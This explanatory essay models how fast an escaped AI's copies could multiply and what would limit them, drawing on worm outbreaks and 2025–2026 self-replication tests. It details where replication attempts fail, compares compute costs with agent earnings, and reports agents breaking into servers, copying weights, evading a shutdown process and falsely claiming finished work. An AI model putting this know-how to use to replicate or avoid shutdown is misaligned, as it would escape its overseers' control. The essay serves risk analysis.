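# What could limit the growth of an escaped AI

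## What counts as a limit on an escaped AI's growth

An escaped AI is an AI system running outside its developer's control, with no person supervising it. As of early December 2026, nobody has reported one. AI developers have been concerned about the possibility for several years, mostly because a system that found a second computer could run a second copy of itself. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all listed self-replication among the dangerous capabilities they watch for.

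Even if an escaped AI could start copying itself, several things could limit how many copies it makes. Copying can fail. Computers cost money, and powerful ones are scarce. Cloud companies can close accounts, police can seize servers, and banks can freeze funds. Other AI systems might compete for the same machines. A government might also react more strongly if it noticed thousands of copies than if it noticed ten.

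These obstacles differ in how they act as well as in how strong they are. An escaped AI would have to overcome some only once. Others would place the same burden on every copy every day, and a few would barely affect a small population but greatly hinder a large one. These kinds are easy to confuse. The price of a data-centre chip, for instance, is a real burden, but if the price stays steady, the burden is no greater for the ten-thousandth copy than for the tenth.

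### Copies and replication

A copy is one running instance of the AI, with the model, software and computing power it needs to act. A file of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stored on a disk is not a copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) makes the same distinction in a mathematical model of AI populations. Moving weights or acquiring a machine doesn't increase the paper's count until there is another active system that can help add more. The papertreats a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system, so the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a single mathematics problem might be 10,000 units or one. Unlike a count of copies, its count also includes AI systems that were already running when the population recruited them.

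Autonomous replication means an AI setting up working copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. The term goes back to a 2023 report from ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became the organisation METR. There Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

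- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into more computing power;
- set itself up on new machines, weights and supporting software included, and improve itself;
- notice when a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

Escaping is not on the list. Kinniment and colleagues left it out on purpose, because somebody might leak or steal the weights, and the question of what the system could then do would remain. Their definition therefore also fits open-weight models, whose weights are public so that anyone can run them on their own hardware. Such a model has nothing to break out of. (The agents of 2023 finished only the easiest of twelve test tasks, and the team judged them "far from capable of ARA".)

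Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) involves several abilities, and replication is only one of them. A computer worm replicates without adapting, and it keeps spreading only while conditions allow it.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues built at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, divides the task differently and includes the escape itself. Its four parts are obtaining resources, exfiltrating the weights (moving them off the developer's machines without permission), replicating onto new computing power, and persisting there for long periods. Persistence is the easiest to overlook, but it may matter most for growth, because a copy that disappears before making another adds nothing to the next generation.

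### What has happened so far

Headlines in 2026 used "escaped" for several kinds of event. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. An AI breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. Both have happened. Full escape, after which the AI runs beyond its developer's reach, and insider infiltration, in which an AI works against an organisation from within, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

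The summer's best-known case combined the two types of escape that have happened. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI models under test left their walled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Other cases were neither type. Scientific American reported that agents in the UK institute's own tests had not broken out when they acted against real people, since the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

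A model that has left its test environment but still runs on its developer's machines does not count as an escaped AI, because it stops when the developer turns those machines off.

Commentary since October has not changed this picture. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, traces three of the year's escape stories to weak points in ordinary infrastructure and the fourth to a controlled study. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) had put three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. A newer and more troubling essay from the same institute, Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. If that is right, the absence of any known escape is weaker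 evidence than it looks.

An escaped AI could get computing power in three broad ways: renting it like any other customer, hijacking other people's machines, or running on somebody else's account, with their credentials and at their expense. Crawley and Tanaka see a precedent in cryptojacking, where criminals mine cryptocurrency on computers they have broken into.

The limits depend on how the AI gets its computing power. If it rents machines, it has to pay for them every day, and the provider may ask who the customer is. Hijacked machines are free to use, but their owners can take them back, and only a limited number are powerful enough to be useful. Using somebody else's account is also free, but the AI may lose access once that person notices the charges. If the account is with the AI's own developer, the extra copies are still on machines the developer can switch off, so they have not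 escaped.

### The growth equation

Growth in the number of copies comes down to additions and losses:

dN/dt = N(b − d)

Each existing copy creates b new working copies per day, and d is the removal rate, the share of copies shut down per day. The number of copies, N, compounds when b is larger than d and shrinks when b is smaller. If the removal rate is constant, a copy lasts 1/d days on average, so it creates an average of b/d others in its lifetime. That ratio is the reproduction number, and it must be more than one for the population to grow.

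Crawley and Tanaka use an equation of the same form:

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Each unit tries to add others. An attempt takes time τ and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its units during each attempt. So b is κq/τ and d is μ/τ, and the population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. For example, if a success adds one unit and 4% of units disappear during each attempt, more than 4% of attempts must succeed. As long as the units work independently, this condition doesn't depend on population size, so a population that cannot grow from ten units cannot grow from ten thousand.

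Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copy earns $120 a day and costs $60 a day to run, and that a new copy costs $600 to set up. Each copy saves $60 a day and can pay for another every ten days, so b = 60/600 = 0.10. If the removal rate is 0.04, the average copy lasts 25 days and the reproduction number is 2.5. The population then grows at 6% a day and doubles in about 11.6 days. Ten copies grow to more than 10,000 in just under four months, and the population keeps growing without limit if these rates stay constant.

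Now suppose the removal rate rises with the population, with d = 0.04 + 0.00001N. At 1,000 copies, the removal rate is 0.05. At 6,000, it reaches 0.10, the same as b, and the population stops growing, though on an average day the copies still create 600 others and lose 600.

If daily earnings double to $240, the daily surplus triples to $180, b rises to 0.30, and growth continues until there are 26,000 copies. If earnings fall to $84, the surplus is $24 and b is 0.04, which only matches the removal rate that the first copies face, so growth never starts. Each extra dollar of daily earnings above $84 raises the stopping point by about 167 copies. At $120, which is 43% above that threshold, the population therefore grows to 6,000.

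The equation describes the average outcome, but a small number of copies can die out by chance. If copies are added and removed at random at the original constant rates, the line that starts from a single copy dies out with probability d/b, which is 40%. With five copies at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is about 1%.

### Four kinds of limit

A fixed barrier is an obstacle that the AI must pass only once, however many copies it makes. The obvious example is getting the weights out of a developer's network. This step is not in the equation because the equation applies only once a first copy exists outside that network. An identity check, in which a provider verifies who a customer is, is not a fixed barrier if every new copy needs its own account. The AI must then pass the check for each copy, so the check is part of the cost of setting up a copy.

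A constant drag is a cost or loss per copy that stays the same however many copies there are. The $60 running cost and the flat 4% removal rate in the example are both constant drags. A constant drag can prevent growth entirely, as the $84 case shows, but one that is too small to stop growth at ten copies will also be too small to stop it at ten million.

Negative feedback is any effect that reduces the growth rate more as the number of copies rises. In the example, the only negative feedback is the term 0.00001N. A ceiling is a maximum population set by something finite. If only 4,000 machines could run the model, the example population would stop growing at 4,000, however much it earned.

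The table uses the same invented numbers to show how drag and feedback can lead to the same final population by different paths. The doubling times apply while the population is still small enough for the feedback to be negligible.

| Change to the invented example | b | d | Early doubling time | Growth stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.00001N | 11.6 days | 6,000 |
| Higher flat removal rate | 0.10 | 0.07 + 0.00001N | 23.1 days | 3,000 |
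| Feedback twice as steep | 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.00002N | 11.6 days | 3,000 |
| Only 4,000 usable machines | 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.00001N | 11.6 days | 4,000 |
| Earnings double | 0.30 | 0.04 + 0.00001N | 2.7 days | 26,000 |
| Earnings double, only 4,000 usable machines | 0.30 | 0.04 + 0.00001N | 2.7 days | 4,000 |

A higher flat removal rate and a steeper feedback both halve the final population, but only the higher flat rate slows growth at the start. Under the steeper feedback, the first hundred copies would still appear on the original doubling schedule, so an observer might well conclude that nothing was limiting growth.

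### Two tests

The first test of a limit is whether it tightens as N rises. The second is whether it tightens or loosens as capability rises, where capability means how well the AI performs the tasks that growth requires, not how many copies exist. In the example, earnings stand in for capability. Doubling them raised the population at which the feedback stops growth from 6,000 to 26,000. It didn't change the limit of 4,000 machines, although the population would fill them much sooner. So a limit can tighten as N rises and still loosen as capability rises. More capable copies might also last longer before anyone finds them, in which case the flat 4% removal rate would fall too.

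Negative feedback also requires more work from defenders than the term 0.00001N suggests. They must shut down 600 copies a day to hold the population steady at 6,000, but 7,800 a day to hold it at 26,000. That is thirteen times the work for a little over four times the population. Automated defences might keep up with that increase, but an office with a fixed staff would not.

Some limits weaken as N, the number of copies, rises. Suppose each copy creates 0.10 others a day, and defenders can shut down at most 300 copies a day, with no other losses. If there are 1,000 copies, defenders can remove 30% of them a day, and the population collapses. If there are 10,000, they can remove only 3% a day, and the population grows. The break-even point is 3,000 copies. Below it the defenders win, and above it each additional copy widens the gap between the number created and the number shut down.

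Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that collaboration among the copies could produce the same pattern. In their model, units pool their work on a joint attempt, so the probability of success, p(N), depends on the population size N. The population shrinks below some critical size and grows rapidly above it, even though no individual unit becomes more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after one of two researchers who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

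The invented example can show this too. Suppose a lone copy earns $72 a day, which makes b = 0.02, half the flat removal rate of 0.04, and each additional copy raises every copy's earnings by three cents a day. A population of 100 shrinks. At about 400 copies, earnings reach $84 and the population holds level. A population of 500 grows at an increasing rate.

How quickly p(N) rises depends on how hard the task is to search. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by a constant factor but solves only a constant share of the cases that were still failing. Extra work therefore brings diminishing returns, and when the chance of success is already high, doubling the number of copies does not come close to doubling it.

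The takeoff also depends on the somewhat doubtful assumption that a joint success adds units in proportion to the current population, as if every copy could use one discovery to bring in others. If each success instead added a fixed number of units, additions per copy would eventually fall as the population grew, and the population could not grow without bound.

Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a toy theory. They hold κ and μ constant, but say a fuller model would use κ(N) if computing power or credentials grow scarce, and μ(N) if larger populations are easier to detect. Both are negative feedbacks that would counteract the gains from collaboration. The equations cannot show whether the feedbacks or the gains are stronger, so Crawley and Tanaka propose measuring this by deploying gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments, with a new estimate for each generation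 of models.

### Two worms that ran into limits

Negative feedback has already slowed computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over the internet without human help. Worms are much simpler than an AI agent, and researchers have recorded some of their growth almost minute by minute.

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected 359,104 computers in about 13 hours. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, reconstructed the outbreak using monitors on blocks of internet addresses in California, which detected infected machines when they tried to reach unused addresses. Growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, and the number of infected machines doubled roughly every 37 minutes. At the peak the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. Growth then slowed, giving the curve of total infections an S shape.

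Most of that shape follows from the way the worm looked for hosts. Each infected machine tried addresses at random, so as the worm spread, a growing share of its successful contacts were with machines that already had it. In the standard model, b shrinks in proportion to the share of vulnerable machines still uninfected, so once half of them are infected, each infected machine spreads the worm at half the original speed. The number of unpatched servers was a ceiling, and random search turned it into negative feedback long before the worm came near it. If an escaped AI needed a scarce type of machine, its search could likewise slow down well before the supply ran out.

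Saturation was only one of the limits on the worm that day. Owners patched, rebooted or disconnected machines, which raised the removal rate. The worm's author had also programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, and Moore and Shannon expected further infections if it had continued. The worm therefore stopped at 359,104 because of the deadline, and the true ceiling was higher. The data are also least complete around the peak, where they would be most useful, because one of the monitors lost its full view of the traffic at about that time.

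The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, spread so fast that it limited its own growth. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 260 times as fast as the Code Red worm. A single infected computer on a one-megabit connection could send out 300 copies a second. Within about three minutes the worm was making more than 55 million infection attempts a second. Its growth then slowed because large parts of the network had no capacity left to carry more of its traffic. In a 2003 release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the researcher David Moore said that Slammer had "basically clogged the available bandwidth and interfered with its own growth".

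This is negative feedback in a pure form, because each additional copy made it harder for the others to spread, and no defender had to notice anything. But the effect was far too weak to offer much protection. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A force can therefore slow growth visibly and still leave the final population close to what it would have been otherwise.

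The two worms' speeds also affected how limits applied to them. Code Red spread slowly enough that people had hours to patch and filter, and some did. Slammer had nearly finished spreading before an administrator could have read an alert, so its removal rate was close to zero during that time. Its speed also made it reach the bandwidth limit within minutes.

Neither worm had the last ability in Kinniment and colleagues' definition, which is to change its approach when growth slows. Neither had to pay for computing, either, because a worm of that period was a small program that ran unnoticed on any vulnerable server at the owner's expense. A copy of a large AI model needs hardware that can hold it, and it has to work once it gets there.

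## How reliably AI systems copy themselves in tests

Copying can fail because the AI doesn't gain control of the new machine, some of the weights don't arrive, or the software that runs them doesn't start. Every failed attempt takes time, so a lower success rate reduces b, the number of new copies that each copy creates per day. A copy that makes five attempts a day and succeeds in one of them has a b of 1.

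Everything researchers know about these rates comes from closed test environments, and nearly all of it dates from the past two years.

### Testing the skills one at a time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first broad set of results in April 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* divides its four domains into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total. Each task tests one skill by itself, where possible against simulated versions of services such as cloud providers. AISI tested skills separately because it reasoned that a model that fails at a necessary skill probably cannot replicate at all. However, a model could pass every task and still fail to combine the skills.

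The seven models that AISI tested did well on tasks with a clear interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a machine of suitable size and send cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic security and to set up an agent from scratch that would keep running. Some failures had little to do with skill, such as when a model claimed to have finished but had done nothing, or refused to continue after noting that the environment was a simulation.

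The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it if the tries are independent. An escaped AI could also retry, but each retry would take time.

Scores then rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 task families from Black and colleagues, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's first review of frontier AI trends, published that December. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and still did worst at the later stages of installing themselves on a machine and keeping access to it.

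A model that scores 60% on tests of separate skills can still have a low success rate on the whole job. If a job had four stages in a row, each with a 60% chance of success, the model would complete it only 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

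In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a test of the whole sequence in one run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a single prompt to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model there. Nobody intervened after that. The researchers had made the server easy to attack by giving its web application one simple weakness and no layers of defence, and the server's hardware could run the model.

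A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests, whether or not that copy could then copy itself. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have no access to theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4 in about seven months. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs when copying itself, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33% while running on a single data-centre chip.

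The table shows where the attempts failed, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. A "hop" is one step in a chain of attacks, when a copy made at the previous step attacks a new machine.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Weights arrived | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
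| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | 114 | 107 | 22 | 10 (9%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 94 | 90 | 16 | 6 (6%) |

The Claude models could all break into the target machine, but they differed in how well they could install a working copy on it. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved the weights but rarely got the model to respond. Opus 4.6 usually completed every step. Among runs that had control of the machine, Opus 4 produced a working copy 6% of the time and Opus 4.6 83% of the time. These rates also matter for an AI that rents its machines, since it doesn't have to break in but still has to install the copy.

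Many of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed at the handover, when the agent that broke in was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying. At the first hop, it did so in only half of the runs that reached this step. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory for text. Better software around the model could probably prevent many of these failures without changing the model.

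The headline success rates exclude refusals. If refusals count as failures, the rate drops to 72% for Opus 4.6, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B's first hop. Excluding them is fair when measuring ability, since anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away. But refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B never refused at the second hop but refused in 78% of runs at the third, so its third-hop success rate is barely above 1% with refusals included. A population of copies that behaved like this would fail in most of its attempts to spread, even if no one tried to stop it.

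The fall from 19% to 9% to 6% could be due to the researchers using a different weakness at each hop, or to chance, because the numbers are small. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 10% to 33% for the first hop, 5% to 15% for the second and 3% to 13% for the third. Both explanations are at least as good as a decline in the copies themselves, since copying doesn't degrade the weights. Air and colleagues conclude that the copies mostly kept their abilities. That seems right for breaking in, which the second-hop copies did more often than the original. However, more of their runs then failed while they were moving and starting the model. An untidy installation left by one copy may make the next one harder to produce, though the data can't settle this.

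For those hops, the researchers saved each successful copy and restarted it for the next step. They also ran one chain without that help, giving Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, exploiting a different weakness each time. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. This one run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In the laboratory version where each copy had to launch the next one itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and the similar but smaller Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

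Opus 4.6's 81% success rate would not carry over to later generations, because it installs a copy of Qwen instead of itself. A population that started this way would have one generation that succeeds 81% of the time, and every later generation would succeed 19% of the time or less. To keep the higher rate, Opus would have to copy its own weights, which it had no access to in this experiment.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

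Palisade measured single attempts against a target that the agent already knew about. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released in June 2026 by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues in a University of Toronto group, describes a test of how far a self-copying system spreads when it has to find its own targets. The group built a worm controlled by an open-weight model from 2025 that is small enough to run on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory. They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time.

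The worm reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%. The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average was about five. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, which made its logs unreliable, so the researchers also checked the machines directly.

Across all 15 releases, the worm made 954 attempts. It identified the right weakness in 785, gained full control in 346 and left a running replica in 306, an overall success rate of 32%. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gets about 37% by multiplying rates that are partly based on averages that weight each machine equally. The 32% figure is better for estimating growth, because a worm makes more of its attempts on difficult machines, and attempts take time whether or not they succeed.

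Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a replica 88% of the time. Much of this success was due to ready-made tools for packaging and installing itself, which the researchers provided after finding that the model kept making syntax errors without them. The ability to replicate therefore depends on the whole system, and better tools can improve it without any change to the model.

Most of these replicas were not copies in the sense used here, because they lacked the computing power to run the model themselves. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU, so the network had room for five new copies by this definition, however many machines the worm reached. Replicas on the other 28 relied on a model running on another machine, and would stop being useful if they could no longer reach one. The researchers also had too few GPUs to equip every test network, so the model ran on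 a shared pool in the main trials. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a new GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, and the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line before levelling off. If every replica had gone on creating others at a steady rate, the line would have curved upward, so each replica must have created fewer copies over a given time as replicas became more numerous. This negative feedback likely arose because the easy machines were infected first and because replicas reserved their targets, so that no two attacked the same machine and later replicas had few targets left.

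Cooperation, however, helped the replicas spread. They shared the passwords they found, and when one replica failed to break into a machine, another often succeeded. Crawley and Tanaka model this kind of benefit from having more replicas. The shortage of targets seems to have outweighed it on a network of 33 machines, but a network that small is weak evidence about the internet, where targets would take far longer to run out.

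### Moving out of the way of a shutdown

A copy also has to keep running. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of machines, with instructions to keep the service available, while an automatic process kept shutting down instances of it to free up resources. The instructions didn't mention copying. To pass, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process would not shut down.

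Of 21 model variants tested, 14 never succeeded in copying themselves. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70% of runs, but in only 40% with extended reasoning switched on.

Models often launched new instances without escaping. Gemini 2.5 Flash went above three instances in 80% of runs but escaped in 20%. Mistral Small 3.1 launched at least one instance in every run, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in 80% of runs, but neither ever escaped. These two models typically kept adding instances to the deployment that the process was shrinking. In the growth equation, this briefly raised N but did not lower d, the removal rate.

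I would not read much into the exact percentages.

Most of the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the agents already had access to the cluster, where a new deployment takes a single command. The test mostly measured judgement, and later models have better judgement. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an earlier study with a similar task, points out that a high rate of successful copying doesn't necessarily mean a high risk, because the risk depends heavily on when an agent copies itself and how far it goes.

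### From success rates to reproduction numbers

If each attempt can add one copy, the reproduction number is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts a copy makes before someone removes it:

R = p × n

To more than replace itself, a copy must make more than 1/p attempts before removal (n > 1/p), where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. That takes more than 5.3 attempts at a 19% success rate and more than 1.2 at 81%. It would take about 11 and 17 attempts at the 9% and 6% rates of Qwen3.5-122B's later hops, and just over 3 at the Toronto worm's 32%.

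Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt takes an hour, whether or not it succeeds, copies with a 19% success rate must survive for more than 5.3 hours on average for their population to grow. Copies with an 81% success rate must survive for more than about an hour and a quarter. If defenders removed copies after four hours on average, the first population would have a reproduction number of 0.76 and would die out, while the second would have a reproduction number of 3.2.

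If no copies were removed, a single copy would grow to about 8 after 12 hours at the lower rate and about 1,240 at the higher one. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator that Palisade built to extrapolate from the test results. Its projections, like any others of this kind, depend heavily on the assumption that agents would spread just as effectively in the real world.

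Failed copying mostly slows growth by a constant proportion, because the success rate doesn't depend on the number of copies as long as they work independently and have plenty of targets. The Toronto results show that the success rate can rise as numbers grow if copies share knowledge, and can fall if easy targets become scarce.

The drag clearly weakens with capability. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 the success rate rose about fourteenfold, and for a fixed number of attempts the reproduction number would rise by the same factor. The trend in hacking skill points the same way. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, where its estimate three months earlier had been 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous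 AI cyber capability advancing?*

On easy targets, more reliable copying would add only modestly to growth, because raising the success rate from 81% to 100% would increase the reproduction number by less than a quarter. Beyond that, a more capable AI would gain by making attempts faster, copying itself to harder targets and surviving longer.

### Why the rates are upper bounds

The tests favored the AI in three ways. The targets were easy, which raises p. There were no defenders, which raises n because nobody removes copies, and probably raises p as well because nobody interrupts attempts. The AI was also told to replicate, which settled in advance whether it would make any attempts. Air and colleagues say that they measured ability, not inclination, and note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

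Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the Palisade system "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases" and that he expects the outcome to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

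Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewall for web applications, no limits on repeated requests and no intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real applications rarely do. They reply that skill at breaking in is improving anyway, and that their own contribution concerns the copying that follows. The table above supports them. The large improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came almost entirely after the break-in, so the targets' weak defences can't explain it. Those weak defences do make 81% a poor guide to what Opus 4.6 would achieve against a defended company.

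Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that size is another obstacle. Older computer worms are tiny, while Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 gigabytes, and moving them across a monitored network should attract attention. Watkins thinks it is infeasible for now for a system as powerful as Mythos to replicate at all, given the resources it needs.

Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that defenders are slow. They cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy would make 240 attempts in that time, and even a 6% success rate would give it about 14 successors. But that median covers intrusions of every kind, many of which use little of the victim's computing power. An AI model that occupies an expensive GPU around the clock is easier to notice, so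 it would probably be detected sooner. The size objection is also stronger for the largest models than for the models that copied themselves in these tests, two of which ran on a single chip.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned in a statement to The Guardian, quoted by Futurism, that stopping a rogue AI may soon be impossible because it could spread across thousands of machines worldwide. That goes further than the paper. The experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they included no defenders and their longest chain was three hops.

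The tests' most serious omission may be the search for targets. Palisade's agents received the address of a machine that was both vulnerable and able to run the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. If, hypothetically, only one in a hundred machines were suitable, an 81% success rate would fall to 0.81%, and a copy would need an average of about 123 attempts to replace itself instead of 1.2. Many of those attempts would be brief, since a quick check can rule a machine out, but the search would still add time that the tests did not measure. Suitable machines may also become more common as models shrink. Anthropic has warned that models could soon copy themselves onto small devices without a data centre (Ganglani, 2026, *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*).

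"Upper bound" also applies only to the systems that researchers tested. Palisade did not tune its software for any particular open-weight model or train any model to replicate, and either step could raise the rates. The Toronto group deliberately left out features that would have helped its worm hide. The newest Claude model in Palisade's results came out in February 2026, and those results may already be out of date, since the rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

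## Compute cost: whether a copy can pay for itself

In the copying tests, researchers supplied the machines. A copy that rents its own machine has to earn the rent, and the provider will switch the machine off when the money runs out.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to fund itself over some period, such as a day:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

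E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs are running the model, using paid outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and wasting work on failures and retries. If a copy runs its own model on rented chips, the cost of running the model and the cost of renting servers are mostly the same expense.

The paper describes three loops such an agent would run. In the earning loop, it does paid work and spends the money on staying online. In the replication loop, it saves until it can afford another machine and starts a copy there, which then earns for itself. In the adaptation loop, it tracks its profits and failures, and tests changes to its strategy before adopting them. The population persists if new copies start faster than existing ones are shut down, which is the condition b > d again. Qu and colleagues think this is possible in the near term, but they concede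 there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long.

### What a copy costs to run

At the end of November 2026, an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip released in 2022, rented for $2.95 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer H200 at $6.88, the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85. The price also depends on how a customer buys. In mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An escaped AI with no contract or bargaining power would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

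Qwen3.5-122B, the open-weight model that copied itself in 19% of Palisade's runs, takes up about 119 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two, which together cost $141.60 a day. A terabyte of storage adds about a dollar a day, based on the commercial price of 20 to 25 euros per terabyte per month given in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026). With an assumed $7.40 a day for tools and fees, the copy costs $150 a day.

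Failed copy attempts add little to the compute cost. At a 19% success rate, a new installation takes an average of 5.3 one-hour attempts, and renting two H100s for that long costs about $31.

Two H100s can also do far more work than a single agent would need for one job at a time. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, estimates that an H100 running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b under ordinary load produces a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for $0.64. The open-weight Kimi 3.1 Pro wrote 8.5 million tokens over the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, or about 70,000 per task. At Ornn's rate, that is less than five cents a task. The true cost would be higher, perhaps many times higher, because agents also read a great deal of text and Kimi is a different model. Even so, the rent per job is small as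 long as the machine stays busy. Rent on an idle machine would be ruinous, so the copy's difficulty is likely to be finding enough paid work.

### What AI agents earn

Real examples of agents earning money are hard to find. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is $29 a day before costs, about a fifth of the rent on two H100s. It would have covered the cost of running a model called MiniMax M2.5, which is about a dollar an hour in some configurations, according to the same paper. But one good week doesn't show that the income would last, or that a second agent could publish another 2,000 posts and earn as much.

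The best evidence on paid work comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed, in fields such as 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project paid $200 and took a person 11.5 hours, but a few large projects raise the average price to $632.60. The AI gets the client's brief and files but is not paid. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

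That rate was 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out in 2025. By July 2026, it was 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, it was 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to a comparison by Anthropic cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

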